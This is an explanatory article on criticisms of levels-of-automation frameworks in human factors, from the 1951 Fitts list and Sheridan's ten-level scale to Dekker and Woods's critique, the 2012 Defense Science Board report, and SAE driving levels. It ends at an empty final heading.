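# Critiques of levels of automation: Dekker and Woods, the Defense Science Board, and the "seven deadly myths"

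## What the Fitts list and the levels of automation say

Levels of automation are ordered scales that rank a system by how much of a task the computer does and how much authority the human keeps. They come from human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. One of the field's oldest design questions is which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a decision researchers call function allocation. Their best-known aids for making it are a list of human and machine strengths from 1951, a ten-step scale from 1978 and a four-stage model from 2000. All three drew heavy criticism, especially from Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, the US Defense Science Board in 2012, and Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues in 2013.

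In these taxonomies, "automation" means a machine doing something that a person used to do, or could do. The term applies to a particular function, so an autopilot automates holding a heading, though the pilot may still do everything else by hand. "Autonomy" is narrower and means a machine's capacity to choose and act for a while without anyone directing it. The ten-step scale comes from the undersea robotics of the 1970s, when engineers expected that capacity to last for short periods under restricted conditions, with a person watching. Defense planners later used "levels of autonomy" for the same kind of scale, usually applied to a whole vehicle or robot.

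### The Fitts list

In the summer of 1950, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University set out to plan research for the future American air traffic control system. They had to guess what people would do in a system that nobody had designed yet. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) did this by comparing people with the machines of the day. Their comparison ends in eleven statements, six favoring humans and five favoring machines.

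| Humans do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to a control signal, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then wiping it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
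| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors gave concrete examples for the entries. On a dark night the human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away. People recognize their own car from any angle, in any light and however dusty it is, which no instrument of 1951 could do. An experienced controller who faces an unprecedented emergency can still draw on memories of somewhat similar ones, and Fitts and his co-authors considered this selective use of memory the larger part of judgment. They gave machines the advantage in reaction time. A person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control even under ideal conditions, and pilots whom experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented took about a second and a half to begin leveling the aircraft once they could see their instruments. People also struggle to forget on command,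 which is a handicap in a job that consists of remembering one set of numbers for a minute and then clearing it from memory for the next.

Later writers shortened "men are better at, machines are better at" to MABA-MABA, an acronym that de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, trace to 1970. They also explain that a designer who took the list literally would automate the functions that machines perform better and assign the others to the human operator. Such a designer would have a computer calculate arrival times for thirty aircraft and a controller decide how to respond to a pilot who has just reported smoke in the cabin. De Winter and Dodou defend the list on philosophical grounds as a theory of which functions end up automated, but they do not recommend using it this way.

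The 1951 group did not treat the list as a rule for allocating tasks either. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build. That warning was sound. The group reported that no one had built a machine that reasons inductively, but by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning as an example. Fitts and colleagues also named several factors that designers have to weigh when allocating tasks but that the comparison left out, including cost, technical feasibility, training, maintenance and the decline of skills that operators seldom use.

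The group concluded that people are poor monitors and that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. A literal reader might expect the reverse, with machines running the system because they are better at routine control while a person watches for trouble. The group thought watching for trouble was one of the worst possible jobs for anyone who has to stay alert. Part of their reasoning was that someone who takes over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. Human factors researchers now call this situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next.

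The same chapter contains a rough ancestor of the later scales. Before comparing abilities, the group sketched four control systems that differ in how much the human takes part:

- fully automatic control
- automatic control with a human monitor
- semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions
- control by people who have better displays, computers and communication links to help them

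They offered these only to illustrate the range of possibilities, and added that the four might not be equally feasible or desirable.

### Ten levels for one decision

A finer scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might jointly run these robots. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms or thrusters that a person controls from a distance. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do one-of-a-kind jobs on its own. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the person gives the computer a task, watches, and steps in when necessary.

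A manipulator then under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is an example of this. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and recorded the position. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a set value, the nut was still on its thread, so the hand let go, went back and turned again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

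Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten of the many arrangements between a human steering every movement and a computer doing the whole job. Their table had one column for what the human does and one for what the computer does. In simplified wording, it reads as follows.

| Level | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the options, selects an action and starts it | Only carries out what the human hands over |
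| 2 | Asks for options, selects one and starts it | Finds the options |
| 3 | Asks for options and a suggestion, selects the same action or a different one, and starts it | Finds the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Starts the selected action, or does not | Finds the options and selects an action |
| 5 | Approves, or does not | Selects an action and starts it if the human approves |
| 6 | Can stop the action | Selects an action, gives notice in good time, and starts it unless the human objects |
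| 7 | Receives a report | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Can ask for a report | Does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | Receives a report if the computer sends one | Does the whole job and determines whether to report |
| 10 | Receives a report if the computer sends one | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report |

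The scale describes a single elementary decision rather than a whole machine, so one machine can be at several levels at once. A drone may keep its wings level with no human involvement while its operator approves every change of course.

The decision in this example is a drone's change of course. The drone is flying a survey route when a storm moves across its path, and the onboard computer works out a detour.

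At level 4 the computer shows the detour on the operator's screen. If the operator likes it, they enter the new route and send the drone along it. If the operator is busy with something else, the drone keeps flying toward the storm.

Level 5 is almost the same for the operator, except that the computer carries out the change after one press of a button. If the operator doesn't respond, the old route still remains in place.

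At level 6 this default is reversed. The computer announces that it will turn in, say, sixty seconds, and then turns unless the operator objects. The operator's job therefore changes from giving permission to catching mistakes before the time runs out. An inattentive operator at level 5 leaves the drone on a bad route even though the computer has found a way around, while at level 6 the same inattention lets through whatever the computer selected, including a detour across airspace that the operator knows is closed but whose closure is missing from the computer's data.

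At level 10, the computer determines whether the storm calls for a detour, flies it if so, and determines whether to tell the operator. The operator might learn about the change from a message, from noticing the drone somewhere unexpected, or not at all. The operator's situation awareness about the route depends on what the computer passes on.

### The table and the short list

Many engineers know the ten levels in a shorter form. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists them in a single column of short phrases, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. This became the version that people usually cite. It leaves out much of the original, although Sheridan co-authored both.

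Arrows joined the two columns of the 1978 table. The entries were verbs such as "requests", "gets", "selects", "approves", "starts" and "tells", and the arrows showed what passed between the person and the computer, and in what order. At level 3, for example, the human sends the computer a request, the computer returns options and a suggestion, and the human makes a selection, which may differ from the suggestion. In the corresponding entry on the short list, the computer narrows the choice to a few alternatives, with no mention of a request. The short list mostly describes the human as someone the computer offers things to, informs or ignores.

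Some of the content also changed. At level 6, the human has plenty of time to stop the action in the 1978 version, but only a restricted time to veto it in the short list. With more time, the drone operator might be able to check an airspace chart instead of guessing.

In the later dispute, the complaint that the levels leave out the exchange between person and machine is strong against the short list but much weaker against the 1978 table. The objection to ranking arrangements by how much the computer does applies to both.

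### Four stages with a scale for each

Besides shortening the list, Parasuraman and colleagues observed in their 2000 paper that the ten levels mostly cover deciding and acting, and that a computer can also take over work that comes before a decision. So they divided a task into four stages and gave each its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

The first stage is acquiring information. Automation here may move a sensor to follow a target or, at a higher level, filter the incoming data so that the operator sees only part of it. The second stage is analyzing information, such as predicting where something will be in five minutes or combining several readings into one number. The third is deciding, which means selecting an action from the alternatives, and the ten levels fit this stage best. The fourth is carrying out the action. A photocopier, for example, may leave the sorting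 and stapling to the user or do both.

The storm-dodging drone is now described by four levels instead of one. Its radar might gather weather data with no human involvement (high on acquisition), and its computer might forecast the storm's path and how much fuel each detour would use (high on analysis). The operator might still have to approve the route (level 5 on decision), after which the autopilot flies it (high on action). A second drone could also be at level 5 on decision but leave its operator to read raw radar returns and estimate the fuel by hand. The two drones would get the same rating on the single scale, even though the second leaves its operator much more to do.

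The model also allows for adaptive automation, in which the level at some stage rises or falls during operation, for example when the operator's workload becomes too high.

They meant the model for designers deciding which functions to automate and how far. A designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then considers how the choice would affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness, tendency to trust the machine without checking, and unused skills. These are the primary criteria. If the choice meets them, the designer considers secondary criteria, chiefly the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and repeats the process if the result is unacceptable. In their example of future air traffic control, they accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analyzing information but recommended low levels for high-risk decisions.

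In their abstract, they say the model provides "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. They are more modest in their conclusion, where they describe it as a simple guide and a starting point and say that they do not claim to offer comprehensive design principles. The model contains no formula that turns workload, reliability and cost into a level, so two careful designers could follow the same steps and reach different answers. They also wrote in the abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

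## Dekker and Woods's 2002 case against dividing tasks between people and machines

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker, then at the Linköping Institute of Technology in Sweden, and David Woods of Ohio State University rejected the Fitts list and the four-stage model, which was then two years old. They argued that such methods cannot help people and automation work together, however finely they divide the tasks. In their view, all of them assume that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. Critics call this belief the substitution myth, a phrase that de Winter and Dodou trace to Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings in 1997.

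### How automation changes the work

The Fitts list compares what people do well with what machines do well, as if neither would change once people start using the machines. Dekker and Woods called this the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a pilot who uses an autopilot to hold a heading may, after some years, be worse at flying by hand and have become good at programming and checking the autopilot. A list of pilots' abilities from before the autopilot would be wrong about both skills.

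Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, restated the argument and said that substitution works only when the parts don't interact with each other and don't wear appreciably. A light bulb comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but a pilot and an autopilot interact, since each responds to what the other has just done.

They also drew on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These may be the hardest parts of the job, and the operator often gets little support with them.

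Some of the new work that machines create is mundane. In 1996, Richard Cook and Woods described what happened when hospitals introduced new equipment for monitoring heart patients on bypass machines. Anesthesia teams found that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if someone set up the display first. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labeled the channels, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to set it up again every time. Someone comparing how well people and machines monitor blood pressure would not have found this task, because the new equipment created it.

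Hollnagel and Dekker use formal notation to explain why a computer creates such tasks. A program has sets of inputs, outputs and internal states. One rule, λ, gives the next state from the current state and the input, and another, δ, gives the output. Both rules cover only the inputs that the designer foresaw. If the person does something else, the machine may do nothing, drop into a default state, or treat the action as a different command and end up in a state that nobody anticipated. The person therefore has to keep track of the machine's state and respond in terms that it can process. This takes effort and makes new kinds of error possible.

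Their cockpit example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software was meant to make the MAX handle more like earlier 737s, and Boeing insisted that pilots who already flew those models needed no further training. The software nevertheless gave pilots a new task. When it pushed the nose down wrongly, they had to recognize what was moving the aircraft and stop it while they were losing height. The pilots in the first crash could not have practiced this, because Boeing had told neither them nor their airline that the software existed.

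The crashes are good evidence that automation can create a new and deadly task, but weaker evidence against methods for dividing tasks between people and machines. A designer who had worked through the questions in the 2000 model about reliability and the consequences of a wrong action might well have objected to the software. Telling the pilots about the software and training them to respond to it might also have helped, whatever method Boeing had used.

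### Deciding when to step in

Dekker and Woods had already studied how work changes in air traffic control. Planners in the 1990s wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, while controllers stood by to deal with exceptions. Dekker and Woods's 1999 paper *To Intervene or not to Intervene* reported an experiment on what this would demand of controllers. The system did not exist yet, so the researchers invented incidents that could happen in it, such as a radio failure, a line of thunderstorms or a loss of cabin pressure. They taught the planned rules to working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers and had them resolve the incidents together.

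If the controllers stepped in early, they took on a heavy workload and had trouble justifying the intervention, since the aim was to let more traffic through. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be getting worse. A computer that flagged exceptions did not solve this problem, because someone had to set the threshold for the alert, and the alert typically came too early or too late.

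Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, which a computer can often detect from their positions. But whether the controller needs to act depends on how well the crews are handling it, which is much harder to measure. Dekker and Woods used the word "exception" only for cases in which the people or machines in charge are not coping, or soon won't be.

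They printed a version of the ten levels in the same article and objected that it leaves out how a supervisor decides when to intervene, when to back off and when to change levels. In the earlier example of a drone rerouting around a storm, level 6 gives the operator a chance to object before the turn. The scale doesn't cover what the operator must check to decide whether to object, or what other work they would have to stop to check it. This objection seems to deserve more attention than the complaint about fixed strengths, because it applies even when a designer has picked a sensible level. The evidence is limited, however, because invented incidents can show what experienced people find hard but not how often the real system would fail.

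### "How do we make them get along together?"

Dekker and Woods advised developers to drop function allocation, or deciding "who does what", and instead work out how to turn automated systems into "team players" that coordinate their work with people.

Their 1999 article gives an example of a poor team player. When steel plants introduced automatic process control in the 1970s, supervisors could see little of what the system was doing. They often could not tell where a fault came from, and they did not know whether their corrections would interfere with those the computer was already making. They frequently let the problem grow. A better system would have shown them what it was compensating for and let them redirect part of its work. For the drone, this might mean a display of the airspace data the computer used for its detour and a way to tell it to pass north of the storm, rather than only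 to approve or reject the route.

Dekker and Woods wanted researchers to stop "re-inventing or refining substitution-based methods", and from their point of view the four-stage model was a refinement, because it replaces one question about who does what with four. But Parasuraman and colleagues had written in their abstract that automation "can impose new coordination demands on the human operator", so the two sides agreed that automation changes people's work but disagreed about design. In the 2000 procedure, the designer chooses a provisional level and then checks its effects on the person, whereas Dekker and Woods wanted coordination to be the subject of the design from the start.

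Their advice to abandon the allocation question goes too far, because somebody still has to decide whether the drone's computer will calculate detours. *How to make the most of your human*, a proposal for airliner cockpits, is more moderate. It starts from the view that allocating work by "who does what best" makes poor use of pilots and may even handicap them. It proposes that the designer first define why the aircraft needs a pilot and then allocate functions to suit that role. Designers would still allocate functions, but they would no longer do so by comparing the abilities of people and machines.

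### The defenders' replies

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their model, and they defended the concepts it relies on. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had argued in 2004 that concepts such as situation awareness were "folk models", everyday ideas that sound scientific but explain little. Parasuraman and his colleagues answered that researchers could measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and had been doing so for decades. For example, an experimenter can freeze a flight simulation and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are, or have operators rate their workload on a standard questionnaire.

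This is a strong reply to the charge of vagueness. If designers can measure these effects, they can discover that a level of automation has changed the work for the worse, and choose another. The reply is less useful against the 1999 finding about intervention, because a low score for situation awareness indicates that the operator has lost track of events but doesn't by itself show what the operator needed to see or when.

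De Winter and Dodou defended the older target, the Fitts list. They judge it as a scientific theory, by standards such as plausibility, simplicity and generality. In their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function if the machine does it better and otherwise have little reason to. More detailed methods tend to be less general. They discuss one that times the messages shown to a driver according to the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and they doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory.

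They also rejected the claim that the list describes people in a vocabulary borrowed from machines. Half of its point is that people can improvise and use judgment, and the foreword to the 1951 report warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behavior. (Fitts was less attached to the list than his defenders are. In 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".)

Their best argument is that engineers cannot use the alternative, theories of human-machine teamwork, to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test against data. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern's remark that engineers will not take seriously a field that gives up on function allocation. This is a fair objection to "get along together" as a design method. But De Winter and Dodou also accept that the list does not model how automation changes people's work,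 which was the main complaint against it. A theory can correctly predict that airlines will automate cruise flight without predicting whether the pilots will be able to take over when the autopilot disconnects.

### Do the levels predict how people perform?

If the levels are useful to designers, moving up them should have consistent effects on people. The best-known test of this is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Degree of automation merges the two dimensions of the four-stage model. It is higher if the computer does more within a stage or if automation extends to a later stage. The measure can't rank a system with a lot of automation at an early stage against one with a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

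For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. The researchers counted results that did not differ significantly as ties.

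In an experiment with three degrees of automation, tau is 1 if every step up brings significantly better performance. If performance is significantly better only at the highest degree, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If no differences are significant, the experiment counts as 0, even if the raw averages differed noticeably.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
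|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, but also with worse recovery from breakdowns and poorer situation awareness. Workload tended to be lower, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The trade-off between routine performance and recovery was strongest in six experiments that compared automating analysis with automating decisions. The average in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although at least two of the six did not measure recovery. This fits the 2000 paper's advice to automate information freely and high-risk decisions sparingly.

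These figures partly support both sides. Dekker and Woods said that automation changes what people are good at, and people did get worse at the manual task as the computer did more of it. But the decline followed the order of the scale, at least on average, and critics who consider the scale useless have to explain why.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the pattern came mostly from students. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their specialty. They listed the results of these four and added early figures from their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator. A dash means there was no result for that measure.

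| Participants | Routine performance | Recovery | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their specialty | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel with partly relevant expertise | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence that levels predict performance in complex work. The nuclear result is especially hard to reconcile with the trade-off, because situation awareness improved as the computer took over more of the operating procedures. The effect was large, with the four levels of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation that other factors in the experiment did not explain.

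Still, only the row for controllers has a figure for recovery, so the other groups provide no test of the meta-analysis's central warning that people cope worse with a breakdown when the computer has been doing more. The table gives control room designers good reason not to rely on averages from student experiments, but it does not show that experts avoid the trade-off.

Their paper was part of a wider exchange around 2017, begun by an article by David Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation. Kaber accepted that individual experiments had given inconsistent results and called for finer-grained models. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They cited a 1985 warning that such methods need large amounts of performance data matched to each new design, and that those data would probably never exist. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*,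 defended the trade-off model and argued that some simplifications and elaborations could make it more useful in design. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan, who had helped create the ten levels, thought a science of function allocation might be unachievable and expected design to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

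Wickens and colleagues revisited the nuclear findings in 2020 and raised objections about statistical power and measurement. Licensed operators are hard to recruit, and in a small sample a real difference can easily fall short of significance, in which case the ranking method records it as zero. Several of the zeros in the table may therefore be weak evidence of no difference. Low power can't so easily explain the gain in situation awareness, which was large and opposite to what the theory predicts, so an objection to that result has to be about whether the researchers measured the right thing.

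Newer research on cars that partly drive themselves has also produced mixed findings, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some studies the automation pushed drivers' mental workload away from a suitable level, while in others workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

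The question that Dekker and Woods wanted to abandon is still in use, in a broader form. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites them in support of moving beyond "who does what" to include ethics and cooperation, but as part of a method for allocating functions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sympathetic to the 2002 critique, caution that teamwork is probably only one factor in how people and automation perform together, and that a designer who considers only teamwork could miss as much as one who considers only levels of automation.

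## The Defense Science Board's 2012 advice to abandon levels of autonomy

While researchers argued over whether levels predict how people perform, the US military services were using them to plan what to build. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advised the Department of Defense to stop using levels for this purpose.

The Board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. In March 2010 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked it how to realize autonomy's battlefield potential as quickly and efficiently as possible. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led the task force. Its ten other members included two retired generals, a retired admiral, employees of large defense contractors, and David Woods, who co-wrote the 2002 paper. Because Woods was on the panel and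 the report cites several of his works, it does not independently confirm the earlier critique. However, the contractor employees and retired commanders who signed it had little stake in a dispute among human factors researchers.

The task force wanted more autonomy, which it defined broadly as any capability that people delegate to a machine. It complained that the services underused proven technology, such as automatic takeoff and landing. Small drones, for example, often needed two soldiers, one to fly and the other to watch the video. The task force thought existing software could let one part-time operator run several of them. It saw levels of autonomy as one of the obstacles to wider adoption.

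### The case against levels

The task force found that the services, and even groups within a single service, were spending a lot of time and money on defining autonomy and on roadmaps that used levels as milestones. Most of these roadmaps seemed to rely on popular versions of Thomas Sheridan's scale.

Suppose a service plans for its survey drones to reach level 5 in three years and level 7 in eight. The plan assigns one level to the whole drone, although its functions can be at different levels and the division of work between operator and drone may change within an hour.

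Higher levels are also not necessarily harder to build, although the plan treats them as if they were. In 2012 some drones could already fly home by themselves after losing radio contact. Nobody can approve or veto the decision to return while the link is down, so it belongs near the top of the scale. Software that monitored a video feed and suggested which activity on the ground deserved attention would be only at about level 3, yet the task force judged that machines still had a limited ability to interpret activity.

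The task force mainly complained that such plans describe what the computer will do rather than what the computer and its crew have to achieve together. Engineers can reach level 7 by building the required functions, but they may have no milestone for a display that shows the operator whether the drone is still following the mission's priorities, or for what happens when the mission changes. According to the task force, the resulting designs are brittle, meaning they tend to fail abruptly in conditions the designers did not plan for. The services then have to add people to fill the gaps.

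The task force also thought that levels of autonomy added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It answered that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines."

Most of these objections apply to the roadmaps rather than to Sheridan's scale, but the task force did not distinguish the two consistently. In the executive summary, it blamed the taxonomies for implying that a vehicle has one level for an entire mission. In the technical chapter, it called this a misreading of Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The chapter is right about the 1978 table, which applies to a single decision and therefore allows a drone to be at several levels at once.

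Even a careful reader of the table, however, learns only how much of a decision the computer handles, not whether that arrangement suits the mission. If many planners mistake the scale from manual to automatic for a series of goals to reach, the numbering is probably partly responsible.

The claim about brittle designs is plausible but poorly documented. In arguing for it, the task force named no program in which a roadmap of levels had led to a brittle system, and it did not compare programs that used levels with those that didn't.

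### Three views and five trade-offs

The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework for reviewing designs, which it described as a candidate for the Pentagon to refine. Reviewers would examine each design from three views.

The *cognitive echelon* view follows the chain of command, from the pilot and sensor operator through the team leader to the mission commander. Most existing autonomy served the pilots, while commanders often still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, a job the task force considered well suited to planning software.

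The *mission timeline* view divides a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Software might plan the route and handle the takeoff, then watch for signs that the plan is out of date, and finally land the aircraft and start processing its data. People and computers would trade roles during the mission.

In the earlier example of a drone rerouting around a storm, the ten-level scale distinguishes between an operator who approves the detour and one who only gets a chance to stop it. A reviewer using the framework's two views would also ask who tells the team leader that a valley will go unwatched for an hour, and whether the longer route leaves enough fuel to reach the planned landing site.

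The *trade space* view covers the drawbacks that adding a capability may create elsewhere. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do but can pop if any of five trade-offs is neglected.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | Possible side effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises | More brittleness |
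| Plans | Efficiency in carrying out a plan against thoroughness in checking it | The system sticks to a wrong plan or has trouble revising it |
| Impact | Centralized against distributed action | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives | A local view against a global one | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

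(One list in the report gives "impact" and "perspectives" each other's definitions, but the report's own table and detailed discussion agree on the meanings above.)

A fast route planner for the storm-dodging drone might save computing time by assuming that the weather forecast is correct, which works unless the storm changes course unexpectedly. A more thorough planner would use more computing power to keep checking the forecast against the radar.

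### The drones that needed more people

The task force illustrated fitness with the growth of drone operations. Planners had expected to maintain about 20 orbits, which are patrols that aircraft take turns flying. Demand rose to 85 round-the-clock orbits, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. At that rate, 85 orbits would have required 14,450 people, compared with 3,400 for the original 20.

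Its example for perspectives was the Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft. The growing volume of Predator data led to 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. According to a passage from the report quoted in FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), each orbit needed 19 analysts and could need as many as 2,000 with newer sensors that film a wide area. At 19 each, all 85 orbits would need 1,615 analysts, which is fewer than one orbit might need with the newer sensors.

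These figures are a good reason to consider analysts before buying a better camera, and they contradict the idea that an unmanned aircraft needs fewer people simply because nobody is on board. But they are not evidence against levels of autonomy. Staff numbers grew because commanders wanted more patrols and the patrols produced more video, and both could have happened without a scale of autonomy. The 5% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the data those soldiers needed.

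The example for responsibility even supports moving to a higher level of autonomy. The task force estimated that the Predator's operating costs could fall by 30% if the aircraft took off and landed by itself.

### A framework that still allocates functions

The first requirement for the new framework was that it make designers state openly which mental tasks and responsibilities they give to the person and which to the computer. This is function allocation, which Woods and Dekker had told developers to drop ten years earlier. Murphy and Shields (2012), in the briefing slides *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, said in a single recommendation that the Pentagon should abandon efforts to define levels and should identify which functions to delegate to the human or the computer.

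The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Murphy and Shields did not assume that the rest of the work stays the same when a function shifts from a person to a computer. On another slide, they noted that such a shift affects the system's performance, cost and staffing. The task force also expected allocations to vary with the phase of the mission and the echelon. In practice, its approach resembles the procedure that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. The task force mainly added the chain of command and the costs of staffing and coordination.

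The framework doesn't really replace the levels. Once reviewers have picked a function, a phase and an echelon, they still need a way to record who does what. One useful entry for the detour, "The computer turns unless the pilot objects", is also level 6. The task force itself described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to extensive delegation, which is the same dimension without discrete steps.

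Another weakness of the framework is its lack of measures. The task force wrote that balancing fitness requires a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields called for new ways to quantify design trade-offs, resilience and the cost of coordination. Without such measures, two reviewers could assess all five trade-offs and still disagree about which of two drones is better. The framework is more useful as a list of questions to ask a contractor than as a way to compare systems.

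### Airlines, drilling rigs and cars

Airlines had meanwhile tried using levels of automation in daily operations. A working group on cockpit automation interviewed airlines for *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The group found that some airlines let pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances. Several had first defined levels rigidly, then concluded from experience that these definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist".

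But pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. One pilot may steer by hand with automatic thrust while another uses the autopilot and sets the thrust manually, and neither is clearly using a higher level of automation. The airlines therefore rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

The working group was also wary of telling confused pilots to turn off all the automation, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. In the FAA's later *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*, advisers on pilot training recalled that the older policies had focused on using the automation or specifying its level, rather than on using it to manage the flight path.

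This is better evidence than the task force had, because the airlines had trained crews on the levels and flown with them. It comes from interviews, though, and doesn't show that flights became safer after the change. It is also stronger evidence against ranking a whole cockpit than against ranking one function at a time. Jamieson and Skraaning considered separate scales for separate functions, but warned that researchers who kept adding scales might describe individual cases instead of making general predictions.

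They also described a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group had been reviewing levels of automation over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was surprised and checked that he had understood. Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This anecdote comes from critics of levels, but the engineers had considered the idea over several meetings.

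Levels became the standard vocabulary in the car industry. The engineering organization SAE International defines six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation), and the US road safety agency adopted them. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over immediately when necessary.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, argued that this scheme repeats mistakes made in aviation. They began with the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga answered that such accidents were foreseeable, and cited the 1951 report by Fitts's group on how poorly people monitor machines. They compared the driver to someone who will get all the blame if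 a job goes wrong, even though a teammate has all the instructions and may drop the job at any moment.

They also cited Sheridan, who wrote in 2018 that he had never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation" and that the agency's categories did not suit their context.

The level number did not cause Huang's crash, since a car with the same software and no official level would have required the same vigilance from its driver. A stronger complaint is that a manufacturer can meet the definition of level 2 by assigning the hardest part of the job to the driver, without showing that drivers can do it. J3016 bases levels on the manufacturer's design intent and requires no measurements. The classification also had legal consequences, because in many US states level 2 was then the highest level that companies could sell without formal regulation.

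The vocabulary also has gaps. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both control the car's motion.

The levels probably caught on with cars because regulators and manufacturers needed a short way to say whether someone has to watch the road. SAE says the levels are meant to aid clear communication and are "not a specification". Airlines and drilling engineers wanted guidance on how to operate or design a particular system, and a single number provided little guidance.

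### What the Pentagon did with the advice

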